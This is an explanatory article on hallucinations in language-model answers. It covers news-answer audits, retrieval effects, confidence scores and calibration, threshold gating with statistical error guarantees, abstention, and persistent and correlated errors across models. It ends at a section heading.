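In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, audited answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The EBU and BBC define a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user.

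*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* lists major accuracy errors in 20% of answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%, which doesn't fit its headline. At least 25% of answers must therefore have had a significant issue without a major accuracy error. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of sourcing problems, so the 76% figure is a poor measure of how often its news answers were false.

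Journalists can recognise a misleading omission that a support checker would miss. But the broadcasters have an interest in the result, because AI answers reduce traffic to their websites and they want more control over how AI companies use their work. The audit is also a year old, and the companies have since replaced the models.

### Different wording, different documents

Retrieval can reduce errors while making some answers less consistent. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested this on two sets of multiple-choice questions based on Wikipedia. They reworded each question automatically and used a word-matching program to retrieve text from Wikipedia. They then sorted the questions into three groups: those a model answered correctly across most rewordings, those it got wrong in the same way, and those on which its answer varied.

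With retrieval, many more questions fell into the consistently correct group. Among the remaining errors, some consistently wrong answers became variable and some variable answers became consistently wrong, but the first change was more common. Rewording changed the retrieved document most often for questions with variable answers. In the shop example, "Can I send back a lamp?" might retrieve the current policy, while "What is your refund period?" retrieves the old one.

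The direction of the result is plausible, but its size may not carry over to current products. The models were older open ones, and nobody checked that the automatic rewordings kept the original meaning. A retriever that matches words is especially sensitive to rewording, so one that uses embeddings might vary less. Hard questions could also cause both unstable retrieval and unstable answers. Changing answers aren't entirely bad for users, since they are easier to notice than a persistent error.

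Live systems also vary when a query is repeated. TRT Haber reports that Full Fact asked chatbots when England last won a major football trophy, and several correctly answered 2025 on some days and wrongly answered 2022 on others. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) cites work by Hu and colleagues in which repeated searches were inconsistent 33% of the time in whether they produced an AI Overview. The football answers could have changed because of retrieval or the chatbots' own randomness.

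### Fresher facts and quicker checks

Grounding is still useful. A model that finished training before June 2025 can't have learned the new rate of asylum support, but it can read the rate on a current page. A company can correct its assistant by replacing a document instead of retraining the model. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) adds that people can inspect retrieved evidence and track its versions, which is much harder with what a model learned in training. It also warns that "retrieval is not proof", because a stale document or a badly matched passage can make an answer look better grounded than it is.

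A good citation also makes checking cheaper. With the figures from the earlier example (a check that catches 80% of errors, a $200 loss and time worth $30 an hour), a ten-minute search costs $5 and is worthwhile only if the answer has more than about a 3% chance of being wrong. Opening a link and finding the supporting sentence takes one minute and costs 50 cents, so it is worthwhile if the chance of error is above about 0.3%. This comparison assumes that both checks catch errors equally well. That isn't true for the shop's old policy, because the link leads to the same outdated 30-day figure.

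Readers seldom open cited sources, even though citations make answers easier to check. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

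The 1% figure may be slightly too low, because the researchers recorded only the first three cited sources and collected the search pages in April, after the visits. The study also can't show that overviews cause people to click less, although the difference in clicks remained after the researchers controlled for the type of search and individual habits. Stronger evidence comes from a randomised field experiment, cited by Xu and colleagues, in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

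Surveys produce higher figures than browsing data. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This is compatible with the browsing data, because someone who opens one link a month can truthfully say yes. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports a survey in 27 countries and regions in which 4% of respondents said they always or often click from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. But the 4% is a share of all respondents, and only about 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, so regular users may click considerably more often than that figure suggests.

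A citation can expose an unsupported claim only if a person or a program compares the claim with the cited page. On about 99% of visits in the American data, the person didn't open any of the recorded sources. Some of those people may not have needed to, since someone who wants a shop's opening hours may reasonably accept the answer, and someone with a medical question may call a doctor instead.

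## Confidence scores and the thresholds that use them

Readers seldom open the sources a chatbot cites, so a developer may prefer to have software pick out the answers a person should check. A confidence gate does this with a confidence score, a number meant to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. The gate releases answers that score above a threshold and withholds the rest or sends them to a reviewer. In the contract example, a gate would help if the model's reading of 04/03/2027 got a low score, because a clerk would then check the contract before the date reached the database.

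### Where the scores come from

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The confidence scores that take the least computation combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36. Their geometric mean, which doesn't fall just because an answer is longer, is about 0.71. Both numbers reflect how probable this particular wording was under the model. A model that divides its probability between "4 March" and "March 4" will get a low score for the date even if it would give the same date every time.

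A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence after the answer, for example as "90%". This works with any model, but the model generates the number the same way it generates the rest of its text.

In a self-check, the developer sends the model its own answer in a second request and asks whether the answer is correct. The score can be a number the model writes or the probability it gives to the word "True". If a different model checks the answer, developers usually call that model a judge.

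Another method asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and measures how far the answers agree. Counting exact matches would treat "15 June" and "June 15" as different answers. Semantic entropy avoids this by first grouping answers that mean the same thing. If a share *pᵢ* of the answers falls into group *i*, then

semantic entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*.

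Five answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, a four-to-one split gives 0.50, and five different answers give 1.61. Low entropy counts as high confidence, so a wrong answer that the model gives repeatedly gets a high confidence score.

Finally, a developer can train a classifier on the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers that represent the text it has processed so far. The developer records the list at the end of each of many answers, labels each answer right or wrong, and fits a formula that predicts the label from the numbers.

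| Score | What the developer needs | Model calls per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to the probabilities | 1 |
| Stated confidence | Text only | 1 |
| Self-check or judge | Text only, or token probabilities if the score is the probability of "True" | 2 |
| Agreement among samples | Text, and for semantic entropy a way to compare meanings | Several, often 5 or 10 |
| Classifier on internal states | The model's internal states and many labelled answers | 1, sometimes with an extra pass over the text |

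The choice of confidence score often depends on whether token probabilities are available. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) reports that they were available from only two of its nine models and that most commercial services hide them.

Extra calls don't necessarily buy a better score. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, compared several scores on maths problems by how well they identified the ones a small model could solve. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement among five answers scored 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75, while the lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76. Maths answers are short and easy to compare, so semantic entropy may have more to offer on questions with wordier answers. (Whichever score a developer chooses, the gate has to receive it, which doesn't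 happen in one toolkit discussed later.)

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the observed share of correct answers. For example, 80% of answers scoring 0.8 should be correct. A score discriminates well if correct answers tend to score higher than incorrect ones. A score can have one of these properties without the other.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. A score of 0.9 for every answer is perfectly calibrated, because 90% of them are correct. But it can't be used to filter out the wrong answers, since any threshold releases either all of the answers or none. Now suppose another score gives 0.6 to every right answer and 0.5 to every wrong one. It is poorly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.55 releases all 900 right answers and none of the wrong ones.

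The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct in bin − average score in bin|.

A common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

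Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor ranking. In the example above, a developer with labelled answers can convert 0.6 to 1 and 0.5 to 0, which fixes the calibration without changing the ranking. When every answer has the same score, no such conversion can separate right answers from wrong ones.

Calibration still matters to anyone who treats the score as a probability. Suppose a two-minute review costs $1 per answer and catches 70% of errors, while each error that gets through costs $200. By the earlier rule, review is worthwhile if the chance of error exceeds 1 ÷ (0.7 × 200), or about 0.7%. The gate should release answers without review only if they score above about 99.3%, and it would release too many if the scores were overconfident.

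### Testing the scores as gates

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) tested how much work could be safely automated using each kind of score. Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with 2 billion parameters, answered 10,705 questions with known answers and got 81% right. The last column below gives the share of answers each gate could release while keeping 95% of the released answers correct.

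| Score | ECE (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) | Released at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.0% |
| Same model as judge | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Laya, a model built for yes-or-no judgements | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.2% |
| Token probabilities | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Classifier on the text alone (best of three) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 22.7% |
| Classifier on internal states | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% |

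The three best-calibrated scores performed worst as gates. Stated confidence took only 8 distinct values across 10,705 answers, and most answers scored close to the model's average accuracy. This kept the calibration error low, much as in the example where every answer scored 0.9.

Laya's scores varied smoothly and were well calibrated, but its highest-scoring answers still included too many wrong ones. Token probabilities worked fairly well only when the researchers averaged them over the answer alone, which gave an AUC of 0.80. Including the surrounding format and a longer explanation in the average lowered the AUC to 0.64.

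The classifier on internal states is a weighted sum of 2,304 numbers, converted to a probability. Its scores were too low on average, but rescaling them reduced the calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing the ranking. At the 95% target, 43% of the answers it sent to reviewers were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

These results come from one small model, and a larger one might well be better at stating its confidence or judging answers. About 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, a dataset in which a supplied passage contains the answer, so they mostly test reading comprehension. On the 164 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the classifier's AUC was 0.62 and the judge's was 0.66, too close to tell apart with so few questions. The researchers also trained the classifiers on about 75,000 labelled answers from the same datasets, while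 the other scores involved no such training. Both researchers work for Egen AI, a consulting company that funded the study, and they have not published their code.

Stated confidence also seems to be coarse in larger models. Sun and colleagues tested nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini, on three sets of two-way questions. Across 25 combinations of model and dataset, stated confidence offered between 1 and 13 usable thresholds, with a median of 6. Typically, 58% of cases shared a single confidence level, so a gate had to release or withhold all of them together. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking worse all six times the researchers tried it.

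They also report that stated confidence ranks cases surprisingly well, which seems to contradict Alves and Vermeersch. But the result is weak evidence that stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Their main ranking measure tests whether a score separates cases where the correct answer is "yes" from cases where it is "no", and a model that usually answers correctly will do well on this even if it states the same confidence every time.

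Asking the model ten sub-questions and combining its replies with a trained formula raised the median number of thresholds to 228. This takes ten calls per case, and it didn't reliably reduce errors. Across all coverage levels, the combined score had the better trade-off between errors and coverage in 10 of the 25 combinations, and the single stated number did in 12.

### What gets past a gate

Coverage is the share of all answers that a gate releases. The accepted error rate, which technical papers call selective risk, is the share of released answers that are wrong. Suppose a gate handles 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong.

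| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 686 | 14 | 700 |
| Sent to reviewers | 214 | 86 | 300 |

The coverage is 70% and the accepted error rate is 14 ÷ 700, or 2%. But reviewers also make mistakes. If they miss 30% of the 86 wrong answers they see, another 26 reach the company's customers, for a total of about 40. That is nearly three times as many as the gate let through, so a report that gives only the 2% omits most of the wrong answers customers receive.

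The gate may still be worth using. If reviewers checked all 1,000 answers at two minutes each and missed 30% of the errors, they would work about 33 hours and 30 wrong answers would get through. With the gate, they work 10 hours and 40 wrong answers get through.

Raising the threshold doesn't always help. Suppose a higher threshold releases 500 answers, 4 of them wrong, and sends reviewers the other 500, 96 of them wrong. If reviewers still miss 30% of the wrong answers they see, about 33 wrong answers are released in total. But if the longer queue makes them less careful and they miss 40%, the total is about 42, slightly worse than with the lower threshold.

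### Setting a threshold from labelled answers

A developer could choose the threshold by trying several on labelled answers and keeping the one that looks best. The trouble is that a threshold can look good by luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a procedure that allows for this:

1. Run the model on a set of questions with known answers, called the calibration set, and record each answer's score and whether it was right.
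2. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at those results.
3. For each candidate, count how many answers it would release and how many of those are wrong.
4. From these counts, calculate an upper bound on the true accepted error rate.
5. Choose the threshold that releases the most answers while its bound stays within the target. If no threshold qualifies, report that the target is out of reach.

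Suppose a candidate threshold releases 700 calibration answers, 14 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate could be higher. The Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard calculation, is the highest true rate at which 14 or fewer errors would occur 5% of the time, which here is about 3.1%. With 100 candidate thresholds, any of them could look good by luck, so the procedure divides the 5% probability by 100, and the bound rises to about 4.4%. A developer could use this threshold if the target error rate were 5%, but not if it were 2%.

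The guarantee is that, with 95% probability, either the procedure finds no suitable threshold or the error rate among released answers is within the target. It covers released answers as a group, so any particular answer can still be wrong, and some kinds of question may have a much higher error rate than others.

Strict error targets need many labels. Even with a single candidate threshold, 25 released answers without an error give an upper bound of 11% on the error rate, which is too high for a 10% target. A 1% target needs at least 299 released answers without an error.

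This approach is a form of risk control, which limits an error rate. The closely related method of conformal prediction instead returns a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. For the ambiguous contract date, the set might be "4 March or 3 April". A clerk could use that, but a database with room for one date couldn't. (Papers on conformal prediction also use "coverage" in another sense, for the probability that the set contains the correct answer.)

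Dong and Shinnou's proof of their guarantee doesn't cover the algorithm as printed. The proof requires a fixed list of thresholds and a correction for the list's length, but the algorithm tries every score in the calibration set and leaves out the correction.

In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show with an exact counterexample that another published rule can exceed its target even when new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. The rule picks the loosest threshold that appears to meet the target, so it can pick one that passed by chance. Their own method's guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, and they note that it doesn't cover each threshold individually. A company that calibrates only once might want a guarantee for the specific threshold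 it uses.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

These guarantees all assume that calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable (shuffling them together would make no statistical difference), which is often untrue in real use.

Suppose that 600 of the 700 released answers in the example were to easy questions, and 2 of those were wrong, while the other 100 were to hard questions, and 12 of those were wrong. Next month, half of the 700 released answers are to hard questions. About 43 will be wrong, an error rate of 6.2% instead of 2%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

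Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions to set thresholds intended to keep the error rate at or below 10%, then applied those thresholds to a mixture in which half the questions were hard. For the model Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of 500 trials. Many of these trials probably exceeded the limit only slightly, since the average error rate was 9.9%.

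The researchers had defined "hard" by the same score that the gate used, which alone could have caused the failure. When they defined difficulty with a different model's scores, the gate still missed its target in 31% to 39% of trials across three models. Without a shift, it missed the target in 9% to 11% of trials, although the method was supposed to allow only 5%. One likely reason is that the procedure searched 100 thresholds without correcting for testing so many.

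Changing the prompt can do more damage. With a threshold set under the default prompt, Qwen3-4B had an error rate of about 7%. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step and kept the same threshold, the error rate rose to 20%. A more formal wording had almost no effect. A developer would have had trouble telling which change mattered without labelled answers from each prompt.

A new threshold can restore the target, but it usually reduces coverage. After recalibration for the reasoning prompt, the error rate fell to 6.7% and coverage fell from 67% to 36%. Alves and Vermeersch also saw coverage fall when they moved their classifier to six other question-answering datasets, on which the model was right 65% of the time. Even with a threshold chosen on the new answers, the share the gate could release at 95% accuracy fell from 62% to 21%. With any of the other scores, it could release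 at most 0.4%.

Salem and colleagues reduced failures considerably by setting separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions. When difficulty was defined independently, the failure rate under the shift fell to between 2% and 7%. The developer must know the relevant groups in advance and have labels for each, so this method won't help with a kind of question that nobody anticipated.

Random mistakes in the labels made the gate release fewer answers. When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels, coverage fell from 85% to under 9%, and the error rate never exceeded its target. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If the online shop labelled its calibration answers using the old returns policy, "30 days" would always be marked correct. The gate could then appear to meet its target while releasing that false answer to every customer who asked.

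### Asking a model to check its own answer

A self-check is attractive because it needs no training data. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested whether it adds anything to token probabilities, which the model already produces when it answers. Five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions by picking the option whose tokens had the highest average probability. Each model was then given its own choice, and the probability it assigned to "True" served as the self-check score.

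| Model and benchmark | AUC, average token probability | AUC, self-check | AUC, total token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |

The self-check worked very well for Qwen-7B on science questions. On TruthfulQA it was weak for most models, and for TinyLlama it tended to score wrong answers above right ones. Rewording the question also made a difference on TruthfulQA, raising a smaller Qwen model's AUC from 0.548 to 0.620.

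The difference fits the earlier point that asking a model again can expose an occasional error but not one it has learned. Phalod suggests a similar explanation but notes that the two benchmarks differ in other ways.

The success on ARC-Challenge may also be partly due to how the models chose their answers. Qwen-7B was only 60% accurate when it chose answers by comparing average token probabilities, whereas Salem and colleagues used a different method on the same benchmark and got 78% to 87% from models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The self-check may therefore have caught mistakes that the models would not have made if asked directly.

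The last column of the table scores each option by the total probability of its tokens instead of the average. Like the average, total probability needs no second call. On TruthfulQA, it did better than the self-check for all three models in the table. On ARC-Challenge, the self-check had the better AUC for Qwen-7B. Its error rate was also lower when half of the answers were released (12.1%, against 14.8% for total probability), but higher when 80% were released (27.1% against 23.5%). The two methods sometimes chose different answers, so the comparison covers how they choose answers as well as how they score confidence.

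### Declining to answer

A model can also act as its own gate by saying "I don't know". As Kalai and colleagues argue, tests that give no credit for this reward guessing. A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a correct answer gains one point, a wrong one loses *k* points and declining scores zero, a model with probability *p* of being right should answer only when

*p* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*).

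With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is worth making. A penalty of one point makes a guess worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a penalty of nine points raises that threshold to 90%. Like the threshold of a gate, the penalty helps only if the model has some signal that separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

Current models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. In the AA-Omniscience results given earlier, Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but declined far less often when it couldn't answer correctly, so greater accuracy doesn't by itself make a model more likely to decline.

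Training can change this, at least in small models. Yang and colleagues had six open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, decide before answering whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. Without training, the models often attempted problems they couldn't solve. The researchers then rewarded each model when its decision matched its record on five earlier attempts at the same problem. On maths, the range of scores for these decisions rose from 0.49–0.74 to 0.75–0.89, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before. The gains on science questions were smaller, and the best score was 0.69.

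The models kept almost all of their problem-solving ability under this training. A simpler method that trained them to copy the correct decision left them with only about a third of their original performance on maths and a fifth on science. That loss also makes the self-assessment inaccurate, because the model learns to describe abilities it no longer has. Both subjects have clear right answers, so it is uncertain how well the training would work on questions about, say, company policy or herbicides.

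Withholding a whole answer when only one detail is doubtful discards useful information. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) split long answers into single claims, ask the model for its confidence in each, and replace doubtful claims with vaguer ones. For example, if its confidence in Amelia Earhart's exact birth date is low, the text might give only the month or the year. Across five models and two benchmarks, this improved the trade-off between errors and retained information by up to 36% on the researchers' summary measure, compared with deleting the doubtful claims.

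Vaguer claims work better in a biography than in a database. "Spring 2027" correctly describes the contract's cancellation deadline, but the reminder program needs an exact date to schedule its message. The method also relies on the model's stated confidence to find doubtful claims, so a false date with a high score stays in the text.

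## False answers that are confident and repeatable

A false answer is hardest to catch when a model gives it confidently every time. Ganesh and colleagues gave two closely related models an exam question about a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease and shuffled the answer options. One model's answer depended on the order of the options. The other consistently chose tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy. Repeating the question with shuffled options would expose the first model's inconsistency but not the second model's error.

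### Why a model repeats a mistake

One likely cause of these answers is a misconception in the training text. When Ganesh's team asked who first refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently answered Rosa Parks. Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier, but far more web pages are about Parks.

Outdated facts can also produce false answers that are confident and repeatable. A model that finished training before June 2025 will probably keep giving £8.86 as the weekly payment for asylum seekers in the United Kingdom whose accommodation provides meals.

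A model that has learned a faulty rule can repeat the same error even on questions that appear nowhere in its training text. For example, a model that reads 04/03/2027 as 3 April when the writer meant 4 March will probably also read 05/06/2027 as 6 May instead of 5 June.

A model may also give the most common answer when it lacks information. Some questions in Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, refer to an image that the model never receives. In one case, a child had a fever and a rash, and the correct diagnosis depended on the pattern of the rash. Without the image, the model kept choosing a more common illness.

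These explanations are partly guesswork. Ganesh's team worked them out afterwards by searching the web for each question. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) says the causes of such errors still need deeper investigation. Some of the "errors" are debatable. TruthfulQA accepts the pair Richard Feynman and Albert Michelson as physics Nobel laureates "from America" but rejects the pair Feynman and Enrico Fermi. The researchers justify this by saying Michelson was born in the United States, but he was born in Prussia.

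### An agreement check on three answers

Suppose a developer samples three answers to each question and flags the question for review unless at least two answers match. The first two rows below come from *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026), and the third is invented.

| Question | Three sampled answers | Correct answer | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sport does Masahito Noto play? | baseball, baseball, baseball | football | Passes |
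| Who composed "The Mission"? | "various", James Horner, The Doors | Ennio Morricone | Flagged |
| What is the capital of France? | Paris, Paris, Paris | Paris | Passes |

The check works on the second question, about the composer, because the model's answers vary, giving a semantic entropy of 1.10. On the first question, all three answers match, as they do for Paris, so semantic entropy is 0 in both cases.

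Taking more samples helps only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If it gives a particular wrong answer 90% of the time, three samples will all repeat it about 73% of the time and ten samples about 35% of the time. If it gives that answer 99.9% of the time, ten samples will all repeat it 99% of the time.

### Consistency and correctness

Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 models on eight benchmarks, varying the prompt while keeping the question the same. They define self-consistency as the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produce the same answer. If a share *pᵢ* of the versions produces answer *i*, this is approximately

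self-consistency = Σ *pᵢ*².

For example, if 18 of 20 versions produce answer A and the other two produce B, self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The researchers count a question as consistent if it scores at least 0.8, even if the most common answer is wrong.

The other measure, ambiguity, is the share of a benchmark's questions on which the answer changes at least once. It ranged from 31% to 70% on Med-HALT and exceeded 50% for 10 of the 16 models. On TruthfulQA it was only 14% to 23%, and most errors were consistent. High ambiguity doesn't mean that a model guesses on half the questions, because a question answered A 18 times and B twice counts as consistent but still adds to the ambiguity.

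The contrast between the benchmarks makes sense, since TruthfulQA was built from questions that many people get wrong in the same way. But part of the contrast may come from the method. The researchers shuffled the answer options on Med-HALT, whereas on TruthfulQA they shuffled six sample questions and answers that came before the real question. Shuffling the options may disturb a model more.

Average accuracy doesn't show how often a model's answers change. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both got about 35% of Med-HALT questions right, and rewriting the prompts changed their scores by less than a percentage point. Yet Llama 2's answer changed on 61% of the questions and Llama 3's on 31%.

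According to the paper, techniques for detecting hallucinations "detect consistency, not correctness". To test this, the researchers calculated four common scores, including one based on the probability of the answer's wording and one from a self-check. For each of 16 models, they averaged the scores of right and wrong answers separately, then tested whether the two averages differed reliably across the models. They did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers. Using four scores on three benchmarks gave 12 tests of each kind.

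The scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 tests, and between right and wrong answers in six, none of them on TruthfulQA. The scores therefore follow consistency more closely than correctness, but with a difference in half of the tests, it is too strong to say that they don't follow correctness.

The tests also provide little evidence of how well a score would sort individual answers, as the researchers acknowledge. A small difference in averages can be statistically significant if it is in the same direction for most models. When the researchers changed the threshold for calling an answer consistent, the results for correctness also changed, although the method as described gives no reason why they should. The models are several years old, the questions are all multiple choice, and the four scores are fairly basic. TruthfulQA provides the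 best evidence for the claim, because a model's errors are most consistent there and none of the scores reliably distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

Persistent errors don't always come from missing or false knowledge. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, studied confident errors on questions that a model had already shown it could answer. Their method has three steps:

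1. Ask a factual question six times. If all six answers are correct, count the model as having the knowledge.
2. Ask the same question with a different but ordinary introduction, and record any wrong answer as an error made despite knowledge.
3. Measure the model's certainty in the wrong answer, and count it as highly certain if it exceeds a threshold.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". Such errors occurred on about 4% to 14% of the questions for which the model had the knowledge, depending on the model, dataset and style of prompt.

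Among errors that models made despite knowing the correct answer, between 9% and 43% were highly certain. If a model makes such errors on 14% of the questions it can answer, and 43% of them are highly certain, it makes highly certain errors of this kind on about 6% of those questions. Both figures are the highest in the paper, so the usual rate is lower. On one of the two datasets, the models failed all six attempts on more than 60% of the questions. The 9% to 43% range does not measure how certain those errors were.

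The cut-off for "highly certain" is partly a matter of choice. The researchers picked the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in samples with equal numbers of each, which was stricter than the threshold they would have got from the natural mix. To check whether the confident errors were just noise, they compared them across different groups of prompts. These errors recurred on the same questions more often than randomly chosen errors did, so rewording a question is less likely to expose them.

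### Detection scores for repeated and varying errors

Darshan and colleagues sampled three answers to each question from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They call an error a "ghost" if more than half of the sampled answers match, and "flickering" otherwise. Disagreement among the answers separated flickering errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.96. For ghosts, the AUC was 0.34 to 0.55, about as good as guessing or worse.

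Much of this gap follows from the definitions, because the researchers used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. They acknowledge this and tried other scores on the same groups. When they compared the wording of the full replies, the AUC was 0.46 to 0.75 for ghosts and 0.69 to 0.88 for flickering errors. This score still measures variation among the same three replies, so it doesn't fully remove the circularity.

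A better test used only one reply at a time. Two of the models were diffusion models, which fill in an answer over many steps instead of writing it from left to right, and the researchers trained a classifier on what happened during those steps. Its AUC was 0.60 to 0.79 for ghosts and 0.64 to 0.89 for flickering errors. The difference was statistically significant on all three datasets for one model but on only one dataset for the other. Ghosts therefore seem detectable, though harder to detect than flickering errors.

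Tan and colleagues used a stricter definition, counting an error as persistent only if the model's default answer and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. The table gives the range of AUCs across four models and two datasets.

| Score | Persistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Self-check | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
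| Classifier on internal states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same classifier plus one on a second model's internal states | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The semantic entropy result again follows largely from the definition, since errors that never vary have almost no entropy. The other rows are more informative because they show that every score does worse on persistent errors, even the classifier, which doesn't compare samples. The classifier still does fairly well, but it needs labelled answers for training, and its performance usually fell when the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other.

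Larger models may not solve the problem. In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much less common as size increased, while the number of persistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If a small model makes 100 varying and 50 persistent errors, and a larger one makes 40 and 50, the larger model is more accurate, but persistent errors make up more than half of its mistakes, compared with a third of the smaller model's. Current leading models are much more capable than any of those tested, so the trend may not hold for them.

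### How often different models make the same mistake

Asking a second model exposes a persistent error only if the second model doesn't repeat it. *Too Consistent to Detect* gives an encouraging figure. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a persistent error, only 9.6% led the larger Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Darshan and colleagues also found that the model matters as well as the question. Asked for Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel, one model said *Bleak House* three times, while another gave three different wrong answers. (The correct answer is *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*.)

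*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how pairs of models answered multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where chance would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the other, where chance would give about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. The errors of more accurate models were also more alike, even across companies, so a company that picks the two best models may get less independence than it expects.

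These percentages have different denominators, which matters for cross-checking. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. Both are wrong on 40 of the same questions, and on 24 of those they give the same wrong answer.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer when both are wrong | 24 ÷ 40 | 60% |
| Share of the first model's errors that the second repeats | 24 ÷ 100 | 24% |
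| Same wrong answer when at least one is wrong | 24 ÷ 160 | 15% |

The second row is the most useful for someone checking the first model's answers. The cross-check would expose 76 of that model's 100 errors, even though the two models agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the measure in the third row on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The measure ranged from 2% to 47% across four example pairs of models, so the choice of second model can make a large difference.

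In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. On one question they all chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. Checking answers against more models would hardly help with these questions. Some of the questions may have faulty answer keys, however, in which case the models agreed on the right answer and the benchmark marked them wrong.

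Shared errors also distort scores when one model judges another. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested judges that counted an answer as right if it matched their own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

### How many errors come from uncertainty

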